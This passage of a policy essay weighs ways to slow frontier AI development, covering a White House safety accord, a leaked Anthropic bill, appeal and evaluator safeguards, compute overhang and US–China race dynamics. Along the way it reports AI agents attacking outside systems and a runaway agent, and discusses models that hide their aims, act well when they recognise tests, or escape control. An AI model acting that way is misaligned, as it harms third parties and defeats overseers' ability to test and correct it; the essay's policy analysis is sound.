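If he is right, the choice is between a power with written limits and an improvised one. Scheuerman's argument that speed favours the executive supports this view. But a pacing law would also create inspectors, chip records and a list of data centres, all of which a government could use in a later crackdown. An improvised crackdown would be cruder, but officials would have less information to work with. Early pacing is therefore safer than a later crackdown only if the law restricts how officials may use the inspectors and records it creates.

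### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should test whether this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should test it again. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

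The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators only loosely. An embedded evaluator might notice that staff had started using a new model too early, but an auditor could meet the accord's requirements by visiting once a year and reading what the company provided.

Popper asked how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Under the accord, the executives who signed it still set the pace, and the public can't vote them out. Their boards may be able to dismiss them, but directors answer to the company, not to the people its models might harm. Voters can replace the president, but the accord creates no new legal requirements for the next one to enforce. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead,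 project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord doesn't concentrate power in a new authority, but it leaves the existing concentration in place. Its best feature is that it adds people who can notice mistakes, and a law could later give them the authority to act on what they find. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

The government has some evaluators of its own. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements give officials information that doesn't come from the companies' own auditors.

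### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

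A model that broke into one company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would probably not meet that high threshold unless officials could show that something far worse was about to follow. Anthropic took the figures from California law, where they were already a compromise.

No agency other than the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and the department would have to bring its case to a federal court. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

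This contrasts with Amodei's own essays. In June he wanted the government to have the power to "block or deter deployment" of risky models, and in November he wanted an agency that could stop training runs. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in a response quoted by Mowshowitz that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that the pacing ideas were too new to put into legal language yet. He also defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial, so the law should guard against abuse, but not with a standard so strict that officials can never use the power when they need it.

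By Popper's test, the draft bill guards well against abuse by the government. A president who wanted to punish a company for its criticism would have to persuade a judge with evidence, and the company could contest the case. Someone who distrusts regulators on Hayekian grounds should like this protection. Hashim thinks the bill reflects Anthropic's experience as a target of what he calls a "capricious executive branch".

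It does much worse at correcting mistakes by companies or in the law itself. Developers would choose their own evaluators and could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours to tell the department, far longer than the two and a half hours OpenAI's staff needed to stop their runaway agent in September.

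Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could improve a bad rule. It would also override several kinds of state law, including laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety. Popperians have a particular reason to regret this, because people can compare the results if California and Illinois adopt different rules, as the school district in the earlier example could compare its schools.

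State experiments with waiting periods wouldn't slow a company that was willing to move its data centre, because it could train a model in the most permissive state and sell it everywhere. State rules on disclosure and incident reporting are harder to avoid, since a state can require reports from any company that does business there. The draft would override these disclosure and reporting rules.

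Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it includes standards for evaluators. Hashim prefers it overall but says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Cimino has since said that Anthropic would revise its wording on state law so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that companies can shut a model down.

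### Safeguards for a speed limit

A pacing law could borrow five safeguards that appear repeatedly in these designs: an expiry date, published criteria, a right of appeal, more than one evaluator, and a rule for loosening the limit. Each can fail if lawmakers write it carelessly.

If a limit has an expiry date, it ends rather than continues when the legislature is deadlocked. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. Congress created Section 702, a power to collect foreigners' communications, in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. For AI, lawmakers could make the waiting period expire each year unless they renewed it, but make the reporting rules and the evaluators' access permanent so that people could see what happened if the limit lapsed.

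Published criteria protect smaller companies, as the argument over the White House framework shows. A government can publish what it tests for, what result lengthens a wait, and why it reached each decision, while keeping the test questions confidential. If it published every question in a test for knowledge of biological weapons, developers could train a model to pass it, and the questions might help someone build a weapon.

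Appeals have to be fast, since a court that takes six months can't help a company with a 90-day wait. Cimino himself mentioned a useful model in American workplace safety law. The labour secretary can ask a judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue an order before the employer has heard about the case. That order lasts no more than five days, so officials soon have to defend it with the employer present. Mowshowitz wants AI law to follow the same sequence, stopping the model first and arguing afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

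People who think a limit is too loose should also be able to appeal it. If only the developer can appeal, officials will hear complaints only about limits that are too strict. An evaluator, a state government or a company whose systems a model had attacked could be allowed to ask a court for a longer wait. The judge would then weigh the harm of acting against the harm of doing nothing, a comparison Calvin found missing from Anthropic's draft.

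Having several evaluators helps only if the developer can't choose among their verdicts. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If the developer can ask five of them and submit the report it likes best, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If an agency picks two and both must approve, the chance is 4%. The stricter arrangement also stops more safe models. If each evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of safe models, 19% will fail to get both approvals. These figures assume that evaluators make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic if they all use the same tests. A levy on the industry could fund the evaluators, so that none depended on pleasing one customer.

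A rule for loosening could be a simple schedule. For example, a wait could start at 90 days, fall by 15 days whenever a frontier model goes six months without a serious incident, and rise by 30 days after each serious incident. After three models without a serious incident, the wait would be 45 days, and one incident would then raise it to 75. Companies could plan around this, and an official who wanted to keep a limit that was no longer needed would have to get the law changed. The schedule might have to restart after a large jump in capability, and someone would have to judge which jumps were large enough.

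The schedule would also give every company a reason to hide its incidents. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who accidentally break a flying rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. A speed limit could copy this by lengthening the wait only for incidents that a company concealed or that outsiders discovered first. Someone would still need the power to stop a company that reported one dangerous failure after another.

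## When would slowing fail to buy useful time?

A rule that lengthens the waiting period after each serious incident can prevent a disaster only if smaller incidents come first. It also depends on foreign rivals not using the delay to pull ahead, and on people at home using it to do something useful. Any of these conditions could fail.

### Succeeding at the first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can reach a safe superintelligence by trial and error. Developers can repeatedly test and fix an AI that is too weak to overpower humanity. But sooner or later they will run one that is strong enough to do so, and if its aims are wrong, nobody will be able to fix them. The methods that developers worked out on weak systems therefore have to work on a strong one the first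 time, since testing a strong enough system would carry the same danger as using it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair in flight. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought the propulsion system had probably leaked. The system's design came from satellites that use their engines soon after launch, but Mars Observer had been traveling for 11 months. NASA learned from the loss and sent more probes. Slowing AI progress would give developers more time before the critical attempt, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, humanity still wouldn't get a second one.

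The AI researcher John Wentworth made the point more generally in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). If people can see what is wrong with an AI and try again, they will probably fix it, so if AI does kill everyone, it will most likely be because something broke that process. Capabilities might rise too fast for anyone to react, a model might behave well during tests because it recognises them as tests, or people might not know what to look for. Wentworth also thinks training a model on human approval can make things worse, because it rewards answers that look good, even when they have faults people miss.

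Slowing directly helps with only one of these problems, the speed of the rise. A model that conceals its aims can keep doing so however long the delay, unless researchers use the time to get better at examining models. Wentworth's reasoning also shows only where the danger lies if there is a catastrophe, not how likely one is. Someone can accept all of it and still think trial and error will probably work.

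In September, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He wrote that Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to about 50, when "You need to stop the car!" After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He wrote that Anthropic's 14-day waits would gain at most 84 days, even if six more generations of Claude came between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point of no return.

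*Stop AI Now*, an essay by a former student of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the same image of a cliff to argue that stopping can't wait until the danger is visible. The cliff could be anywhere, and the speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised researchers.

Whether the metaphor supports slowing or stopping depends heavily on how thick the fog is. On a dry road, a car needs about 25 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 65 metres from 90 km/h, so a driver who can see 40 metres ahead should slow to 50 and carry on. Only a driver who can see almost nothing has to stop. For AI, visibility is how well evaluators can predict what the next model will do. People who want to pace AI think evaluators can predict this to some extent, or will soon be able to, while Häggström thinks they can predict almost nothing.

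### Would smaller warnings come first?

Some people expect AI systems to fail in visible ways long before they are dangerous enough to end the world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's view that applications such as self-driving cars have to encounter failures in real conditions and learn from them.

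Whether a warning comes may depend on how big each step is. Suppose there is a range of ability in which an AI would try to escape human control and fail, and that the range is as wide as six months of progress at today's pace. If each new model is four months of progress ahead of the last, at least one model has to land in the range. If each is 12 months ahead, the chance that one lands there is a half, and if each is 24 months ahead, it is a quarter:

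chance of a warning = width of the range ÷ size of the step (up to 1)

Capping how much capability can grow from one model to the next makes each step smaller and a warning more likely. A 90-day wait doesn't make the steps smaller, but it gives people more time to notice a warning and act on it. A long pause followed by one enormous training run could skip the range of capability in which a warning would appear.

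There might also be no level of capability at which an AI would try to escape and fail. An AI capable enough to plan an escape may also be capable enough to know that it would fail, and so behave well until it could succeed. In that case, no pace of development would produce failed escapes as a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares differ most on this point from people who want to pace AI.

The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that dangerous AI behavior will give early warning. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems when they were too weak to do great harm, without waiting to become stronger. But they were recklessly pursuing their tasks, and nobody has found that they had a patient plan of their own. The incidents therefore suggest that recklessness will show early, and are much weaker evidence about deception.

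Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) in a personal capacity. His basic argument is that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe. Opponents of restraint can deny that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down a great deal. If they accept that there are some, he says, their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying.

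Carlsmith would apply restraint again at each new level of capability, with a real way to meet the standard and move on, rather than pause once until researchers solve the problem for good. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would prevent both the deaths and the other catastrophes, he estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that, because researchers would start with the easiest improvements.

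By the same reasoning, he criticises advocates who want restraint however low the risk is, or who would lift a limit only after something like a formal proof of safety. He also says restraint could do more harm than good by concentrating power, giving authoritarian states an advantage, provoking a backlash, or delaying progress that then arrives all at once. He would therefore "build the brakes" now, so that people can slow AI if the evidence justifies it, and keep checking whether the benefits of using them still outweigh the harms.

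### Progress that piles up

Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), the position that a developer who sees the danger should stop without waiting for anyone else. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. One objection is that the others would carry on. Carlsmith notes that a company that drops out could still share its safety research with everyone, but would lose any say over how fast the frontier moves.

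Even if every company stopped, some inputs to AI would keep improving. Unused hardware and methods, known as capability overhang, would pile up during a slowdown and allow a sudden jump when it ended. Suppose the chips available for one training run triple each year, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. During a two-year pause, the available chips would increase 9-fold and the methods would improve 8-fold, so the first big run afterwards could use 72 times as much effective compute as the last run before the pause. Without the pause, the same increase would have come in several steps, and people would have seen the results of each.

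An overhang can't push AI beyond where it would have been without a pause, so at worst AI returns to its old path in one leap. Society would have had a two-year pause, but it would lose most of the delay and the intermediate models that might have served as a warning.

Nobody knows how large an overhang would be. Methods would probably improve more slowly in a pause, because researchers find better ones by running large experiments. Chip makers might also build less if their biggest customers stopped training. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had quickly returned to their old trend after a slowdown, and found no convincing example. Few of those technologies, though, had an input like chips, which keeps accumulating while people are not allowed to use it.

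A limit that doesn't slow research mostly postpones progress that developers can later catch up on. The closest thing to a numerical estimate is Lifland's forecast for Anthropic's six-week training delay, which implies that the company will make up more than nine-tenths of the lost time. Larsen and Dean, by contrast, expect a 15% cap on research compute to cause a full year's delay, since it slows the research itself.

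Even the compute cap would leave an overhang if a government lifted it all at once. Research would jump from 15% of a company's compute to something like 64%, more than four times as much. The plan also moves compute to paying customers, and companies could use the extra revenue to buy more chips. The government could avoid most of the jump in research compute by raising the cap a few points at a time. A waiting period has less of this problem, because it stores up at most one model that the developer has finished but not yet put to use.

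### How far behind is China?

President Trump objected to Amodei's September proposal because the United States was "leading China on AI" and he wanted to keep it that way. How much the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, and estimates from late 2026 differ. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI (October 2026) found that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months. Ahmed cited American limits on chip exports, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).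 None of these estimates covers unreleased models.

Lifland expects a legal waiting period to cause a delay of about two months. If Chinese developers didn't slow at all, that delay would use up most of a three-month lead but less than a quarter of a nine-month one.

Chinese companies might well slow too, however. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the right question is how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

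This distinction leads to a simple estimate. Suppose that a share h of China's progress is homegrown and would continue as before, that the rest slows along with American progress, and that American companies cut their pace by a fraction s. Then

time until China draws level = current lead ÷ (h × s)

The table shows the result if American companies go half as fast.

| Lead today | All of China's progress is homegrown | Half is | A quarter is |
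|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 9 months | 18 months | 3 years | 6 years |

Nobody has a good estimate of the homegrown share. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said that greater efficiency also helped explain the labs' progress. The formula may also overstate the case for pacing, because Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models for some time after newer ones stopped arriving.

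Compute may matter more than the lead in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, but Parrack thinks this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split every problem into parts that run in parallel. This is roughly a square-root relationship, in which four times the compute doubles the speed.

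Larsen and Dean's plan looks workable on these figures. If an American lab cut capability research from 64% to 19% of its compute while a Chinese lab stayed at 64%, the two would have almost the same compute for research (3.5 × 19 ÷ 64 is about 1.04). The American lead would stop growing, but ordinary research wouldn't close it quickly. With a 15% cap, the American lab would be about a tenth slower than its rival. Most of the American compute would still be serving customers. Parrack counts that as a strategic advantage in itself, because the US could run far more AI workers and defenders than China.

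Parrack warns that none of this holds if China can steal the models. American labs are not on track to keep out a hostile state's spies, so a lead of any length could vanish overnight. Parrack sees this as a reason to pace AI, because companies could use the time to improve their security. Slowing down without improving security would make the lead easier to take.

A complete halt would be harder to sustain than a slower pace. Carlsmith works out how long a rival with less compute would take to match a leader that stood still:

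time = months for methods to halve the compute needed × log₂(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute)

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a rival with a tenth of the compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Ho and colleagues later estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would cut those times to about 15 and 31 months. Methods should improve more slowly during a halt, but they are harder to police than data centres. Carlsmith concludes that an international limit on compute could hold for at least a few years, but doubts it could last for decades.

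### Would China slow down too?

Chinese officials first responded to the September proposals for a slowdown by dismissing them as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. John Strand, who runs a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

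Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the problem may be easier than that. In his example, a country that rushes to superintelligence alone has a 50% chance of causing extinction. If its rival gets there first, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. To turn this into payoffs, suppose a country values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 20, one with shared influence at 60, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that a country that rushes reaches superintelligence first.

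| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 90% × 60 = 54 | 40% × 20 = 8 |
| Rush | 50% × 100 = 50 | 50% × 100 = 50 |

Each country's best choice is to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their places. Neither country needs a treaty to want to hold back, but each needs good reason to think the other will. A country that announces its rival is certain to race may cause the race.

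The result depends on how bad each country thinks the other's rule would be. If shared influence is valued halfway between the other two futures, a country should hold back when its rival does, as long as it values a future led by the rival at more than about 11 on this scale. Someone who thinks the rival's rule is as bad as extinction would rush regardless. So would a government that doesn't believe in the risk, as Carlsmith points out.

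China's government may be in that last group. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese planners don't really believe in superintelligence, and that they accept being a year or two behind in models and hope to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. If so, a modest American slowdown is less likely to set off a Chinese sprint, but China also has less reason to sign a treaty against a danger it doesn't expect.

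The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September, around a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't slow anything or let either side check the other's claims. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 didn't either, but the two governments signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends using the existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

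The value of such an agreement would depend on verification. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme, which the convention had no effective inspections to expose. Inspecting AI could also leak technical secrets. Carlsmith notes that an international body would need to see how a company built a new American model before approving it, and the US government would assume that the details would reach the Chinese government. Any leak would help whatever secret projects the agreement had missed.

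### What does an open society owe to its own security?

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which he called his war effort, Popper argued that intolerant people will destroy tolerance in a society that tolerates everyone without limit, and that a tolerant society may use force against those who refuse to argue. A Popperian therefore has to ask who would gain from a slowdown. If an authoritarian state used AI to make its power permanent, its people could no longer correct its mistakes, and perhaps nobody else could either.

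Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI in a 2026 policy paper that describes two possible situations in 2028. In the better one, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened chip controls, disrupted distillation and adopted AI quickly. Anthropic adds that a large lead would help them engage with Chinese experts on safety. Amodei's plan also seeks coordination with China while keeping the export controls. The controls give American companies room to slow down, but they also give Beijing a reason to see a proposed slowdown as another way to hold China back.

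An article in Lawfare criticises the assumption, used by politicians of both parties, that the United States is in an AI race it must win at all costs. Racing can also damage an open society from within. A government that hurried to build superintelligence before its rivals would probably do it in secret, without public debate. The officials in charge would hold more power at home than any elected government has had, and voters might find it very hard to remove them.

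Carlsmith takes both dangers seriously and thinks safety advocates have sometimes been too unwilling to admit the trade-off. For a Popperian, much depends on which mistakes people could still undo. A democracy that slows by two months and finds its lead shrinking can speed up again, but it can't undo losing control of a superintelligence or falling so far behind that a rival can dictate to it. This supports small slowdowns that stay well within the lead, with frequent checks on the lead. It is a weaker reason for a long halt by the United States alone.

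A government could take some steps now that make sense whether or not it slows AI. Protecting model weights from theft preserves the lead and makes any later slowdown safer. Regularly measuring Chinese capabilities would replace the guesses in the table above. Lifland would also try to slow China down if talks failed.

### What could anyone do with a year?

The time may also be wasted. Amodei asked about the 2023 letter what anyone would have done with the extra time, and the same question applies to every later proposal. People who want a slowdown propose very different uses for it, which would require very different amounts of time.

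Amodei wants a year or two for alignment research and public debate, while Lifland wants many years. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect humans to solve alignment at their current level of intelligence, and would use the time to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith estimates that enhancing people biologically and then having them do the research would probably take more than a decade. Copying human brains in software might be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. A one-year slowdown would therefore give Amodei much of the time he wants but would be far too short for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan.

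Whether slowing buys useful time also depends on the kind of slowdown. Human safety researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith puts much of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research. That work needs a lot of compute and fairly capable models. Buterin's worldwide cut would take away most of the compute, and a ban on new models would hold models at their current capability. Larsen and Dean's plan, by contrast, would nearly triple the share of compute for other research, including safety.

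Anyone who slows AI could set an aim in advance, as Popper's piecemeal reformer does. Carlsmith's threshold of up to one percentage point of risk a year is a reasonable aim, but nobody can measure the risk so precisely. People would have to aim for results they can observe instead.

| Task | What a year might allow | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping agents inside test environments | Rebuilt environments and automatic shutdown | Hired attackers can't get an agent out, and surprise drills stop one within minutes |
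| Finding hidden aims in a model | Better tools for examining models | Auditors find aims that another team has planted, without knowing what they are |
| Protecting weights | Tighter access and fewer copies | Hired intruders with a state's resources fail to steal them |
| Making law | One statute, and the start of an agency | The agency has decided a real case and someone has appealed |

Marks and colleagues (2025) have already tried the test for hidden aims in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed. Repeating the exercise every few months with harder cases would show whether the tools were improving. It wouldn't prove that the tools could find an aim nobody had planted, which might look quite different.

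A year can be enough for lawmakers to write down an agreement, but reaching one can take much longer. When Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, most of the public agreed that something had gone badly wrong. By the end of July 2002, Congress had passed a corporate accounting law that created a body to oversee auditors, and that body began inspections in 2003. The European Union took more than three years to get its AI Act from a proposal into force, partly because its members disagreed about what they were regulating. Congress can also act too fast. It passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001, and Americans argued for years afterwards about the surveillance it allowed.

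If nobody uses the time well, ending the slowdown would let AI speed up with no better protection than before, while extending it would reward the people who had wasted it, including any company that liked having its rivals held back. The government could instead set the length of the slowdown by the danger and penalize companies separately for a lack of progress. Lifland and colleagues' rule that companies must publish nearly everything they produce with their safety compute would help, because outsiders could see which company had produced little. A government could then charge that company a levy or give part of its safety compute to independent researchers.

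Evaluators would also need to know how fast safety work was improving before the slowdown. If auditors found 50% of planted aims one year and 60% the next, then finding 70% after a year of slower development would only continue the earlier trend. Companies would therefore have to start recording these scores before development slowed.
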